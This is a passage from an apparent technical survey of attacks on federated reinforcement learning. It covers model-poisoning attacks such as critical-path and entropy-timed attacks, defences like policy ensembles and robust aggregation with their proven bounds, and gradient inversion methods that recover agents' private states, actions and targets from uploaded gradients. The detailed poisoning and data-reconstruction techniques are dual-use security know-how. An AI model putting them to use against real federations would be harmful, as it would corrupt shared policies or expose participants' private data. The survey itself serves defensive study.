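Chengze Zhang, Jia Wang and Xianghui Cao took another approach in 2025, critical-path poisoning, which Zheng and Chen describe as selectively perturbing critical model components. A filter based on total distance might miss a concentrated change. If a policy has 400 parameters and honest noise of 0.01 in each, an honest upload typically lies about 0.2 from the average. A filter that accepts this distance would also accept a forged upload that matches the average in 399 parameters and shifts the last one by 0.2, which is 20 times its normal noise. A coordinate-wise median would limit that shift because it compares the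 forged value only with the other agents' values for the same parameter.

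## Policy ensembles, selectively timed attacks and proven limits

A robust aggregation rule still produces a single global policy, so a forged update that gets past the rule affects every agent. Fang and colleagues, who also designed the Normalized attack, proposed a defence that trains several policies separately and combines them by voting.

### How the ensemble works

The server assigns each agent to one of K groups using a fixed hash of its ID. Each group separately trains its own policy, using a rule such as the median or FedPG-BR to combine its members' updates. After training, an agent runs all K policies in every state. If actions are discrete, it takes the one with the most votes, breaking ties in favor of the lowest-numbered action. If actions are continuous, it takes the geometric median of the policies' outputs.

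A malicious agent can spoil at most one policy, and this limits its effect on the vote. For a given state, let v(x) be the number of votes the winning action x would receive if every agent were honest, and v(y) the number for the runner-up y. The theorem for discrete actions guarantees that x still wins if the number of malicious agents is no more than

n′ = (v(x) − v(y) − t)/2, rounded down

Here t is 1 if y would win a tie against x, and 0 otherwise. The division by two reflects the worst case, in which a spoiled policy switches its vote from x to y and closes the gap by two. With five groups and two possible actions, the formula gives:

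| Vote without an attack | Malicious agents tolerated |
|---|---|
| 5–0 | 2 |
| 4–1 | 1 |
| 3–2 | 0 |

The guarantee applies to one state at a time, and the vote may be unanimous in one state and split in the next. It means only that the attack won't change the action, whether or not that action was a good one. It also assumes that a group without malicious agents would learn the same policy with or without the attack, although in practice trajectories differ somewhat between training runs.

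A server under attack can't see the clean vote, but it can sometimes use the same argument to infer the clean winner from the vote it receives. If that vote is 5–0 and at most two agents can be malicious, at least three untouched policies chose the winning action, so it would have won without the attack.

For continuous actions, let a be the geometric median without an attack, a′ the one with it, and w the largest distance from a to any of the K clean actions. If n′ malicious agents take part and n′ is less than K/2, then

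‖a′ − a‖ ≤ 2w(K − n′)/(K − 2n′)

With five groups, the bound is about 2.7w for one malicious agent and 6w for two. In the inverted pendulum task, the force ranges from −3 to 3, so two actions can never differ by more than 6, and the 6w bound is uninformative once w reaches 1. A much tighter limit holds there because the action is a single number, which makes the geometric median the same as the ordinary median. If three of the five actions are clean, the median must lie between the smallest and largest of those three, and it can't move by more than w.

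### Nine attackers in five groups

The ensemble did very well in Fang and colleagues' tests with 30 agents, nine of them malicious. In CartPole under the Normalized attack, five groups that each used FedPG-BR and combined their policies by vote earned a reward of 500, the maximum, compared with 101.4 for a single policy.

The theorem doesn't explain this result, since with five groups it covers at most two malicious agents. It could still apply if all nine malicious agents were in the same two groups, but with random groups of six the probability of that is about 1 in 6,500. To tolerate nine malicious agents regardless of how they are grouped, the server would need at least 19 groups, most of them with only one or two members.

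Much of the protection must therefore come from the aggregation rule inside each group. Fang and colleagues' results support this, because the ensemble remained vulnerable when the groups used plain averaging. A random group of six contains 1.8 of the nine attackers on average, few enough that a robust rule might work. About 24% of the time, a group contains three or more attackers and loses its honest majority. On average this affects about one of the five groups, and the other four can outvote it.

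It is still unclear why FedPG-BR failed against the same proportion of attackers in a single pool of 30 agents. The reason may be its distance threshold, which depends on the number of agents and, with the paper's settings, would be about 19% tighter for six agents than for 30. Alternatively, five damaged policies may make different mistakes, which a vote can correct. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. The ensemble also held up in CartPole when 40% of the agents were malicious, even though random grouping would then leave an average of 2.3 of the five groups without an honest majority.

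The ensemble's robustness also depends on how it combines the actions. In the inverted pendulum task, it became vulnerable again when it used a plain average or a trimmed mean of the five actions. Fang and colleagues attribute the trimmed mean's failure to its handling of one coordinate at a time, but this task has only one coordinate. It more likely failed because it trimmed too few actions to remove every poisoned one.

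The main drawback of the ensemble is that each policy learns from fewer agents. According to Fan and colleagues' bound, an honest agent in a group of six needs about 2.9 times as many trajectories as one in a federation of 30. In tests without attackers, ensembles matched plain averaging, but in the pendulum task both had reached the maximum reward by the end, which would hide any difference in learning speed.

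### Attacking when the policy is undecided

In October 2026, Zheng and Chen published an attack that damaged this kind of ensemble. Earlier forged updates did not target particular moments in a run. Zheng and Chen's malicious agents follow the policy normally and try to change its behaviour only in states where its choice of action is uncertain. The attack requires no knowledge of the other agents' updates or the server's aggregation rule.

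Entropy measures a policy's uncertainty. It is highest when all actions are equally likely and zero when one action is certain. A small change in a policy's parameters usually has the most effect where entropy is high. At the warehouse junction, changing θ by a small amount d changes the chance p of a right turn by about p(1 − p)d, which is 0.25d when p is 50% but only 0.05d when p is 95%. Zheng and Chen prove that for two actions, under a simplifying condition on the network, ranking states by entropy also ranks them by sensitivity to parameter changes. With more than two actions the rankings can differ, so entropy indicates sensitivity only roughly.

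They compared several schedules on the lunar lander task, with an ensemble of five groups using FedPG-BR. The construction of the malicious updates stayed the same, and only the choice of states varied. The table shows the loss, meaning the clean policy's return minus the attacked policy's return, in three settings with one training run each:

| States the attack used | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Mean loss |
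|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain states, about 5.7% | 148.17 | 137.48 | 370.59 | 218.75 |
| Random states, about 7.2% | 197.86 | 59.25 | 90.64 | 115.92 |
| Random states, 15% | −15.89 | 50.01 | 273.79 | 102.64 |
| All states | −4.28 | 36.65 | 49.78 | 27.38 |

Choosing uncertain states nearly doubled the mean loss compared with random timing at a similar rate, but random timing did more harm in the first setting. Most of the difference comes from the third setting, without which the means would be 143 for uncertain states and 129 for random timing. Results also varied a lot between similar runs. Random timing caused a loss of 198 in the first setting, but another random schedule, tested only there, caused a loss of 92. Every selective schedule caused a higher mean loss than attacking in all states, which is fairly good evidence that timing matters, but the evidence that uncertain states are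 the best choice is weaker.

In the third setting, the ensemble's five policies disagreed in 98% of decisions under attack, and the two leading actions tied in 38%. At one point in a descent, two policies voted to fire the main engine, two voted to do nothing and one voted to fire a side engine. The ensemble broke the tie by doing nothing, and the lander crashed about 200 steps later. Zheng and Chen treat this decision as the turning point, but many other decisions could have contributed.

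These results are consistent with Fang and colleagues' theorem, which requires a majority of the policies to be clean. Zheng and Chen placed two of their ten malicious agents in each group of six, so all five policies could be poisoned. Even without malicious agents, the ensemble had ties in 7.9% of its decisions, and in those states the theorem gives no guarantee against even one malicious agent.

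The attack's effect varied widely with the task and the aggregation rule. This table compares mean losses for a single policy and for the ensemble:

| Rule | Lunar lander, single | Lunar lander, ensemble | Acrobot, single | Acrobot, ensemble | CartPole, single | CartPole, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −57.19 | 79.90 | 351.17 | 120.50 | 1.63 | 3.00 |
| FedPG-BR | 288.01 | 218.75 | 70.63 | 194.80 | 114.27 | 110.63 |
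| Median | 434.35 | 175.83 | 284.87 | 151.17 | 42.80 | 8.80 |
| Trimmed mean | 193.38 | 173.96 | 312.97 | 323.97 | 5.87 | 66.40 |

The ensemble reduced the loss in seven of the 12 comparisons and increased it in five. In the lunar lander task with plain averaging, the single policy gained points under attack in all three settings (39, 71 and 62). Zheng and Chen interpret this gain as a limit of the attack, but they don't establish why the attack helped. In CartPole, the average loss can hide large differences between runs. With trimmed-mean aggregation, the ensemble's average loss of 66.40 came from losses of 0, 184 and 15.

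The attack was also unreliable with continuous actions. A common type of continuous policy adds the same amount of randomness in every state, so its entropy is constant and the attacker can't use it to choose which states to attack. In a continuous version of the lunar lander, the median loss was −23 for one version of the attack and 82 for another, and even the stronger version improved the policy in one setting.

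### Looking for attackers in past rounds

Fan and colleagues' server keeps no record of past uploads, but a record could help expose attackers if the same agents attack throughout training. Zheng and Chen used the lunar lander task to test two defences based on this idea.

One defence compares the direction of each upload with that round's median to find agents that keep deviating in the same way. Malicious agents had an average score of 0.586, against 0.215 for honest ones, but the server rejected only about a third of malicious updates. The losses in the three settings were 49, 154 and 90, so the defence failed to protect the policy in two of them.

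The other defence accumulates evidence against each agent over many rounds. It detected 97.5% to 98.5% of malicious updates but also rejected 22.7% to 31.8% of honest ones. The median loss fell to 38, but the largest was 82, well above the limit of 49.7 that Zheng and Chen had set in advance. When nobody attacked, the defence reduced the policy's return to 88.6% of normal.

That effect may account for part of the remaining loss. In a round with ten malicious and 20 honest agents, rejecting 98% of the malicious updates and 27% of the honest ones leaves an average of 0.2 malicious updates and 14.6 honest ones. An 11.4% reduction from the clean ensemble's mean return of 229 is about 26 points, before any harm from malicious updates that are accepted.

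Zheng and Chen also suggest monitoring how policies behave in particular states and how often agents visit those states. The server would then need either its own copy of the environment or information that FRL is supposed to keep private.

### Upper and lower bounds for Q-learning

Experiments can only show how a defence performs against the attacks someone has tried. *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* proves a guarantee against any behaviour by a minority of agents, for federated Q-learning with a table of values. Its method, Robust Async-Fed-Q, works like this:

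1. The server sends the current Q-table to all agents.
2. Each agent collects many transitions without changing the table. For every state and action, it averages the targets r + γ max Q(s′, a′) that it observed.
3. The agents upload these averages, and the server combines them entry by entry with a version of the trimmed mean.
4. The server moves its table towards the result and starts the next round.

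As at the warehouse junction, averaging before uploading leaves an attacker less room to hide. Suppose N agents each collect T transitions, and a share ε of them is malicious. Let λ be the frequency with which agents encounter the rarest combination of state and action, and R the largest possible reward. With high probability, the largest error in the final Q-table is at most of the order

R/(1 − γ)^(5/2) × [ 1/√(λNT) + ε/√(λT) ]

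This leaves out logarithmic factors and a term that quickly becomes negligible. The first part in the brackets is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as more agents join. The second is the effect of the attackers, which shrinks only as each agent collects more data. The second part is larger when ε exceeds 1/√N, meaning that more than √N agents are malicious, or more than ten in a federation of 100. Fan and colleagues' bound for policy gradients has the same threshold.

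The paper also proves that no method can avoid the second part. Its lower bound holds even in an easy problem with one state and one action, where the server receives the raw rewards. For any method, there is an environment in which it has at least a 25% chance of an error of the order εR/((1 − γ)√T).

The proof relies on the attackers making two different environments look the same. Suppose each honest agent averages 100 rewards with a standard deviation of 1, so the averages have a standard deviation of 0.1. If each agent has a 10% chance of being malicious, the attackers can choose false rewards that hide a difference of about 0.028 between two possible mean rewards. Since the server can't tell which mean is correct, its estimate must be off by at least 0.014 in one of the two cases. With γ = 0.9, this becomes an error of 0.14 in the Q-value. Adding more agents wouldn't remove this error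 if the share of attackers stayed the same.

The paper describes its upper and lower bounds as nearly matching, which is true for ε and T but not for γ. With γ = 0.9, the upper bound's factor of 1/(1 − γ)^(5/2) is 316, whereas the lower bound's factor is 10.

The upper bound also holds only with very large amounts of data. For 100 states, five actions, γ = 0.9 and 95% confidence, it requires at least 64 agents and more than 400 million transitions from each. In simulations, the method worked with far less data. With 2,000 agents, plain averaging failed when only 0.1% were malicious, while the robust method remained stable at every proportion of malicious agents tested. Raising the number of transitions per round from 500 to 64,000 cut the final error about tenfold, close to the factor of 11 that the theory predicts.

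Consecutive transitions in a run are related, so the proof also keeps only one transition out of every τ, where τ is large enough to make the remaining ones nearly independent. This helps with the proof but can waste data in practice. In a small test with 8,400 transitions per agent, the error was 0.02 when agents kept all of them and 4.98 when they kept one in 140, the rate the theory prescribes.

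*Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) gives a simpler result, which assumes that each agent has a simulator that can produce a transition from any state and action. The server divides the uploads into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages, much as the ensemble divides agents and combines their policies' actions. The attackers' effect in this bound is proportional to √ε, instead of ε as in the trimmed-mean bound. If 1% of agents are malicious, their effect is nearly five times smaller in the trimmed-mean bound, including its logarithmic factor in ε but ignoring constants.

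### Policy gradients with a server

*Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries* (Ganesh, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bounds the gap between the final policy's return and the best possible return, whereas Fan and colleagues' theorem guarantees only a small gradient. The method works as long as fewer than half of the agents are malicious, and the server needs no trajectories of its own.

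Ignoring logarithmic factors, the gap after T rounds is at most of the order

b + 1/√(NT) + κ/√T

The constant b is the part that more training can't remove, because the policy's network may be unable to represent the best behaviour. It is very small if the network is flexible enough. The constant κ depends on the aggregation rule, whose result is never further from the average of the honest uploads than κ times the largest distance between any two of them.

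Achieving a low κ can take a lot of computation. Minimum-diameter averaging takes the mean of the group of N − f uploads that lie closest together, where f is the number of malicious agents. With nine malicious agents out of 30, its κ is 0.86, but a direct search would have to compare 14 million groups. The trimmed mean needs little computation, but its κ is 3.9 for a policy with 400 parameters. With minimum-diameter averaging, the attackers' effect again starts to dominate once they number more than about √N.

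The guarantee also requires that, at every point in training, any change to the parameters has at least some minimum effect on the policy's action probabilities. The warehouse policy doesn't meet this condition because its sensitivity, p(1 − p), approaches zero as the robots become certain to turn right. Ganesh and colleagues note that the condition holds for some policies with continuous actions. They also describe their result as optimal, but the lower bound they cite is for a simpler optimisation problem, and they say only that they believe it also applies to theirs.

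Ganesh and colleagues tested six robust aggregation rules with three malicious agents out of ten. All six reached the maximum reward in CartPole, but only minimum-diameter averaging did so consistently in the inverted pendulum task. Agents that acted at random were harder to filter out than agents that forged their updates, because the random agents' gradients came from real experience. The experiments did not include the Normalized attack.

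### Policy gradients without a server

All the methods above rely on a trusted server. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* presents DecByzPG, a method that needs no server. Each agent sends its gradient to all the others, then filters the gradients it receives and uses them to update its own copy of the policy. A malicious agent can send different values to different agents, which would make the honest agents' copies drift apart. To limit this drift, the agents exchange their policy parameters several times before the next update. Each exchange at least halves the largest distance between any two copies within a large group of honest agents, so ten exchanges reduce it by a factor of more than 1,000.

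Without a server, the method tolerates malicious agents only if they make up less than a quarter of all agents, rather than less than half. It also requires more communication. With 13 agents, each exchange takes 156 messages, and that number grows roughly with the square of the number of agents.

The theorem guarantees only a small gradient, and not necessarily for every honest agent. If a fixed share of agents is malicious, the number of trajectories each agent needs grows like 1/g⁴, where g is the target size of the gradient, compared with 1/g³ for a single agent using the same kind of variance reduction. When g is small enough, the bounds therefore show no benefit from joining. In experiments with three malicious agents out of 13, however, honest agents in CartPole and the lunar lander learned faster than an agent training alone, and nearly as fast as a federation without attackers.

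### What the proofs assume about the environment

The convergence results for Q-learning and policy gradients assume that every agent acts in its own copy of the same Markov decision process, so trajectories differ only by chance and by how each agent explores. This assumption is reasonable for identical simulators but doubtful for hospitals with different patients. When environments differ, an honest agent's update may be unusual because of its environment, and the theorems don't establish how well a server could distinguish such an update from an attack.

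*Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* relaxes one part of this assumption by allowing each agent to see only some of the states. It still requires that, for every state-action pair, fewer than half of the agents that can observe it are malicious. A small minority of the federation can therefore control an area that few agents visit. If only three of 100 warehouse robots enter a certain aisle and two of those three are malicious, the other 97 can't correct what the two report.

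The voting theorem of Fang and colleagues doesn't need identical environments, because it only counts how many policies an attacker could have spoiled.

None of these guarantees apply when the agents act together in one physical environment. In *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, Sun and Wang (2026) study a team whose compromised members secretly replace their own part of a joint action. Filtering messages can't undo an action that has already affected everyone. They also prove that a team can't always learn to protect itself by watching the results. An attacker that holds back during training leaves no evidence of the damage it could do, so two situations that call for different precautions can produce the same data.

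## What a shared value gradient reveals about one transition

The attacks described so far all change what the server receives. An attacker who wants an agent's private experience can instead work backwards from an unaltered upload, without interfering with training. This technique, called gradient inversion, comes from supervised federated learning, where participants train on labelled examples, such as photographs tagged with the object they show.

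### Guessing data until the gradients match

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, introduced the basic method, gradient matching. The attacker has the model's parameters W and the gradient g that a participant computed from a private input x and label y. The attack works like this:

1. The attacker fills a made-up input x̃ and label ỹ with random numbers.
2. It computes the gradient that this made-up example would produce.
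3. It measures the squared distance between that gradient and g.
4. It adjusts x̃ and ỹ to shrink the distance, then returns to step 2.

In symbols, the attacker looks for the x̃ and ỹ that minimise

‖∇L(x̃, ỹ; W) − g‖²

where L is the training loss. Training adjusts the parameters to fit the data, whereas this search keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the data.

Suppose a model predicts wx + b, with w = 1 and b = 0, and its loss is half the squared error. The private example x = 2, y = 1 has an error of 1, so the gradient is 2 for the weight and 1 for the bias. A guess of x̃ = 1, ỹ = 0 gives a gradient of 1 for each, so its squared distance from the private example's gradient is 1. Only x̃ = 2, ỹ = 1 matches both parts of the gradient. But if the attacker saw only the weight's gradient, x̃ = 1, ỹ = −1 would match it too. A perfect match therefore identifies the private data only if no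 other data would produce the same gradient.

Zhu and colleagues recovered small images almost pixel for pixel and sentences almost word for word. Their search needs second derivatives, so for images they replaced the network's ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, with smooth ones. They also used untrained networks. In *Inverting Gradients*, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) extended the attack to deep, trained ReLU networks by comparing only the directions of the gradients and penalising noisy images.

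### Where these attacks stand

*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes how later attacks adopted generative models and extended to larger batches, several rounds of updates and text. Some attacks no longer use a search. For example, *Gradient Inversion Transcript* (Chen and Liu, 2025) trains a separate network on known pairs of data and gradients to convert new gradients directly into data.

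The privacy risk depends heavily on the network attacked. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) found that gradient matching largely fails against modern image networks, even when the gradient comes from one image and the attacker knows its label. Their study excludes attackers with learned knowledge of the data and leaves open whether the result applies to other kinds of data, such as tables of medical records.

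Networks that begin with a fully connected layer, in which every unit receives the whole input, are much more exposed. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, attacked such networks with exact formulas instead of a search. They recovered about 95% of 128 photographs from one gradient averaged over them, without interfering in training. *SPEAR++* (2025), which also improves exact attacks, describes the conditions that make gradient inversion a realistic threat as poorly understood.

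Agents in tasks such as CartPole and Hopper observe a short list of numbers and commonly use small, fully connected networks, so the exact formulas are more relevant to them.

### Recovering the state

The derivations below assume that an agent uploads the gradient of its value network's loss for a single transition, (Q(s, a) − y)∇Q(s, a), with the target y held fixed.

A unit in the first layer computes z = w · s + b from the state s, which later layers use. Let c be the rate at which the loss changes with z. By the chain rule, the gradient is cs for the unit's weights and c for its bias. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives s for any nonzero c. This result comes from *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* (Phong, Aono and colleagues, 2017).

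For example, if the weight gradient is (1.0, −0.5) and the bias gradient is 0.5, the state is (2, −1). The attacker needs no search and no knowledge of the environment.

The division works if at least one unit has a non-zero bias gradient. A ReLU unit has one only if its z is positive. If the network's prediction exactly equals the target, the whole gradient is zero and the upload reveals nothing about the state. If the error is small but not zero, the state can still be recovered because the error cancels in the division, though rounding or added noise could then hide the state more easily.

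*Minimal Model Structure Analysis for Input Reconstruction in Federated Learning* (2020) shows that a network needs only one hidden unit for an attacker to recover a single input. Leaving out the first layer's biases doesn't prevent recovery if a later fully connected layer has biases and every layer before it is also fully connected. Geiping and colleagues proved that the attacker can then work backwards to the input one layer at a time.

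### Recovering the action and the target

Suppose the state (2, −1) is a robot's position on a floor plan. The robot moves left, and its target y is 2. Its value network has one hidden ReLU unit and one output per action:

| Parameter | Current value | Uploaded gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit, weights | (2, −1) | (1.0, −0.5) |
| Hidden unit, bias | 1 | 0.5 |
| Output for left, weight | 0.5 | 6 |
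| Output for left, bias | 0 | 1 |
| Output for right, weight | 0.25 | 0 |
| Output for right, bias | 0 | 0 |

The loss contains only the prediction for the action the robot took, so only that action's output has a non-zero gradient. The attacker can see at once from this that the robot moved left.

The gradient of that output's bias is the prediction error, Q(s, a) − y = 1. Dividing the output's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives 6, the value the hidden unit sent to the output. The predicted value was therefore 0.5 × 6 = 3, and the target was 3 − 1 = 2. This calculation uses only the last layer, so it works with any kind of earlier layers.

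The closest supervised parallel is *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which exactly recovers both the inputs and the continuous targets of regression models. Its attack assumes a malicious server that alters the model's parameters to separate the examples in a large batch, a step that is unnecessary when there is only one transition.

To recover y by gradient matching on a value network, an attacker needs a distance measure that accounts for the gradient's length, because y in the formula above affects only that length and whether the gradient points forwards or backwards along ∇Q(s, a). Matching directions alone would show whether y was above or below the prediction, but not the value of y. Geiping and colleagues compare only directions because they consider a gradient's length informative mainly about how far training has progressed. He and Anle use the ordinary squared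 distance, which keeps the information about length.

### Many transitions with the same target

The attacker now knows s, a and y, but still has to find the reward r and the next state s′. The agent computes the target, y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), before the gradient and treats it as a constant, so r and s′ affect the upload only through y. With γ = 0.9 and y = 2, a reward of 1.1 followed by a state worth 1.0 gives the same gradient as a reward of 0.2 followed by a state worth 2.0.

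Many next states can also share one value. If the robot uses the network above to value its next state, all these transitions produce exactly the gradient in the previous table:

| Reward | Next state | Value of next state | Move from (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (1, −1) | 2.0 | One step left |
| 1.1 | (0, −1) | 1.0 | Two steps left |
| 1.1 | (1, 1) | 1.0 | A diagonal jump |
| −0.7 | (2, −1) | 3.0 | None |

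If the first row is the real transition, the others are pseudo-solutions, which match the gradient but didn't happen. If the robot moves one step at a time, the second and third rows are impossible. The last row is harder to rule out, because the robot might have hit a wall, received a penalty of 0.7 and stayed where it was.

More computing power doesn't help a gradient-matching attack choose between pairs of reward r and next state s′ that give the same target. The search stops adjusting its guesses once they produce the right target, so the pair it finds depends on the random numbers it started from. He and Anle, who identified this problem, describe it as an ambiguity in the whole transition. In the robot's network it affects only r and s′, because the gradient determines the state s and action a. If the search returned the wrong s or a, it would have failed to match the gradient.

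Extra information can let the attacker work out how much of y comes from the reward and how much from future value. He and Anle's attack adds prior knowledge of plausible states, rewards and transitions. If every step earns a reward of 1, as in CartPole, the attacker can calculate the value of the next state, but not the state itself. If the attacker knows that a transition ended the run, they also know that y is just the reward, because there is no future value to add.

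An agent that uploads a gradient after every step would reveal more, because the state in its next upload is the s′ missing from the current one. An attacker who recovers (1, −1) from the next gradient can then work out that the reward was 0.2. This works only if the uploads arrive in order. Many value-based agents instead train on transitions drawn at random from a store of past experience, so their consecutive gradients usually don't come from consecutive steps.

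To check which next states fit y, the attacker also needs the network used to estimate the next state's value. This is often a target network, an older copy of the value network. The attacker can still recover y without it.

### Critics with other inputs

Some critics take both the state and the action as inputs, which is common when actions are continuous, such as a force or a steering angle. If both inputs enter the first layer, the same division recovers both.

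Other critics estimate V(s) from the state alone. The gradient is then (V(s) − y)∇V(s), with y = r + γV(s′). The attacker can still recover s and y, but the gradient no longer depends directly on the action.

| Critic | Recoverable from one gradient | Still ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Q, one output per action | s, a, y | r, s′ |
| Q, action as an input | s, a, y | r, s′ |
| V, state only | s, y | a, r, s′ |

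He and Anle define a value function of the state alone in their background section, but the loss they attack uses Q(s, a). Only Q(s, a) would let an attacker recover actions directly from the critic's gradient.

If the agent also uploads its policy gradient, this can reveal the missing action. Suppose a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The agent takes the second, and its advantage over the critic's prediction is 2. The policy gradient for the three output biases is then −1.0, 1.4 and −0.4. The action taken is the one whose gradient has a different sign from the others. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) used a similar property to read the correct label from a classifier's gradient.

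With only two actions, the signs always differ, so the attacker also needs to know whether the advantage was positive or negative. The critic's gradient for the same transition shows this, because the advantage is y − V(s).

### Images and convolutional networks

Agents that take images as input, such as those that play Atari games, usually process them with convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies each small filter at many positions in the image, so the filter's gradient sums contributions from all those positions. Dividing a filter's weight gradient by its bias gradient therefore gives a weighted mix of image patches, not the image itself.

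The attacker can still apply the division at the first fully connected layer. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) does this for networks with convolutional layers followed by a fully connected one. This recovers the features that the convolutional layers extracted, and the attacker then has to reconstruct the image from them. For a single transition, the last layer still reveals the action and the target exactly, so the state is the difficult part to recover.

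Small details of the network can affect how hard it is to reconstruct an input from its gradient. Valadi and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet18, a standard image network, that differed only in whether normalisation came before or after each convolution. When the networks normalised each image using its own statistics, as they do in training, gradient matching recovered recognisable content from the version that normalised before each convolution but not from the other.

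### Batches of transitions

An agent usually averages its gradient over a batch of transitions before uploading it. The division then gives a weighted mix of all the states that activated the unit, and some of the weights can be negative. Suppose the robot's batch contains a second left move, from (1, 1), with a target of 1.5. The network predicts 1.0 for it, so the error is −0.5. Averaging the two gradients and dividing gives

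2 × (2, −1) − 1 × (1, 1) = (3, −3)

The robot was never at (3, −3), and that point doesn't lie between the two real positions. Negative weights are likely in value learning because some predictions are too high and others too low.

Having one output per action in the value network helps the attacker somewhat, because transitions with different actions affect different outputs. If no action repeats in the batch, the attacker can still recover each target separately from the last layer's gradient. The lunar lander has four actions, so any batch of five or more transitions must repeat an action.

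If only one state in the batch activates a particular ReLU unit, an attacker can recover that state exactly from the unit's gradients. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi then calculate the recovered example's contribution to the whole gradient and subtract it. This may leave other units with only one unknown example, so the process can repeat until no unit isolates one.

Recovery can become much less complete as batches grow. In experiments on smartphone movement data, which resemble an agent's sensor readings more than photographs do, an attacker who only observed the gradients recovered every example in batches of 64, 48% in batches of 128 and 12% in batches of 256. These figures come from classifiers with 1,000 first-layer units and random starting weights. Each unit can reveal at most one example, so a smaller value network would limit the attack further. The method also identifies each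 example's label from a short list of classes, whereas for a value network it would have to recover a continuous target as well as an action.

Batches in FRL can be much larger than this. In Fang and colleagues' CartPole tests, each agent averaged its policy gradient over 16 trajectories of up to 500 steps, so one upload could combine 8,000 transitions.

### Several local steps

When an agent uploads its parameters after several local steps, Geiping and colleagues simulate all the steps on the guessed data and compare the total parameter change with the real one. The attacker needs to know the step size and the number of steps, although it could find the number of steps by trial and error if there are only a few.

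In their tests, an image was no harder to reconstruct after 100 local steps, but every step used that same image. The first-layer formula similarly still works if an agent takes several plain gradient steps on one transition. Each step changes a unit's weights by some factor times s and its bias by that same factor, so dividing the total weight change by the total bias change still gives s.

Ma and colleagues' agents, by contrast, collect new trajectories at every local step, so the total change mixes transitions from many policies. An attacker who simulates the steps has to guess all of this data together. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave extending their exact method to several local steps for future work.

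The agent's optimiser can also prevent the division from recovering the state's values. Many agents use Adam, which scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. In the first step after a fresh start, Adam moves almost every parameter with a non-zero gradient by the same distance. Dividing a weight's change by the bias's change then gives about 1 or −1, which reveals only the sign of that entry of the state.

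## Reconstructing training data from gradients: method and results

An attacker can use exact formulas to recover the state, action and target from one transition's gradient, but not the reward or next state. He and Anle's Regularization Gradient Inversion Attack (RGIA) is meant to reconstruct the state, action, reward and next state by adding outside knowledge of the environment to gradient matching.

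He and Anle describe their work as the first study of data reconstruction in FRL. It does seem to be the first such attack on a simulated federation, but Li, Ding and Zhao had already reconstructed single transitions from the gradients of two reinforcement learning algorithms in *Privacy Risks in Reinforcement Learning for Household Robots* (2023). They gave federated learning as the reason an attacker might have such gradients. Their simulated robot looked at objects in 120 rooms. The attack on a value network's gradients identified the action in all 240 test samples and estimated the target to within about 1% on average.

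It also recovered recognisable colour images, with a mean peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 21 decibels. At 20 decibels the typical pixel error is 10% of the full brightness range, and at 40 decibels it is 1%. Li and colleagues did not try to reconstruct the next state, and they noted that an attacker may be unable to recover a reward that the gradient calculation doesn't use directly.

### Three penalties

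RGIA searches for the state, action, reward and next state by gradient matching, with three penalties added to the usual squared distance. It minimises

‖g̃ − g‖² + λ(w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃)

Here g is the uploaded gradient, g̃ is the gradient that the guess would produce, and λ and the w's are weights. The penalties are:

| Penalty | Formula | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| State, P₁ | ‖s̃ − μ‖² | States close to μ, the average state in the attacker's prior data |
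| Reward, P₂ | Squared distance outside the range r_min to r_max | Rewards the environment can give |
| Dynamics, P₃ | ‖f(s̃, ã) − s̃′‖² | Next states that f, a model trained on the prior data, predicts |

In the example of the robot that moved left from (2, −1), four combinations of reward and next state matched the gradient. The state penalty is the same for all four, because it applies only to the current state, which they share. If rewards in this environment run from −1 to 1, the reward penalty is higher for the two combinations with a reward of 1.1. A model that has learned that "left" means one step left predicts (1, −1) as the next state, so the dynamics penalty is lowest for the real transition. The reward of 0.2 can then be calculated from the target.

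The dynamics penalty therefore contributes most to the reconstruction, but only if f is accurate. If a wall stopped the robot, for example, f must predict that the wall would stop it. When the same action can lead to several next states, a model that minimises squared error predicts their average, which may be a state that never occurs.

A small, fully connected network's gradient already determines the current state, but with a convolutional network many images may match the gradient almost equally well. The state penalty steers the search away from images that look like noise, but it also pulls correct answers towards the average. For example, if the gradient mismatch is 99(s̃ − 2)² and the penalty is s̃², the total is lowest at 1.98 instead of the true value of 2.

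### What the theorem shows

He and Anle prove that the penalties narrow the set of possible solutions. The real transition matches the gradient perfectly and its reward is within range, so its objective value is λ(w₁d + w₃e), where d is the real state's squared distance from μ and e is the squared error of f on the real transition. The best guess has an objective value no higher than this, so its gradient mismatch is at most λ(w₁d + w₃e) and its weighted penalties add up to at most w₁d + w₃e.

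This does not make the solution unique, because other transitions can satisfy the same limits and may have a lower objective value than the real one. The theorem also concerns the best possible guess, whereas gradient descent from a random start may stop at a worse one. In the main text, He and Anle state a stronger version, in which the best guess matches the gradient exactly, but the proof in their appendix supports only the approximate version.

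They also state that the best guess always has a reward within the allowed range, however small the reward penalty's weight, but this is not true in general. Suppose the mismatch is (r̃ − 2)², the highest possible reward is 1, and the penalty above that is (r̃ − 1)². Their sum is lowest at r̃ = 1.5, which is outside the range. A heavier penalty brings the reward closer to 1 but never all the way.

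### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs an individual agent's gradient, the current value network, the range of rewards, and prior data equal to 0.3% of the training set (about 3,000 of a million transitions). If the agents use a separate target network, the attack's formula requires that too.

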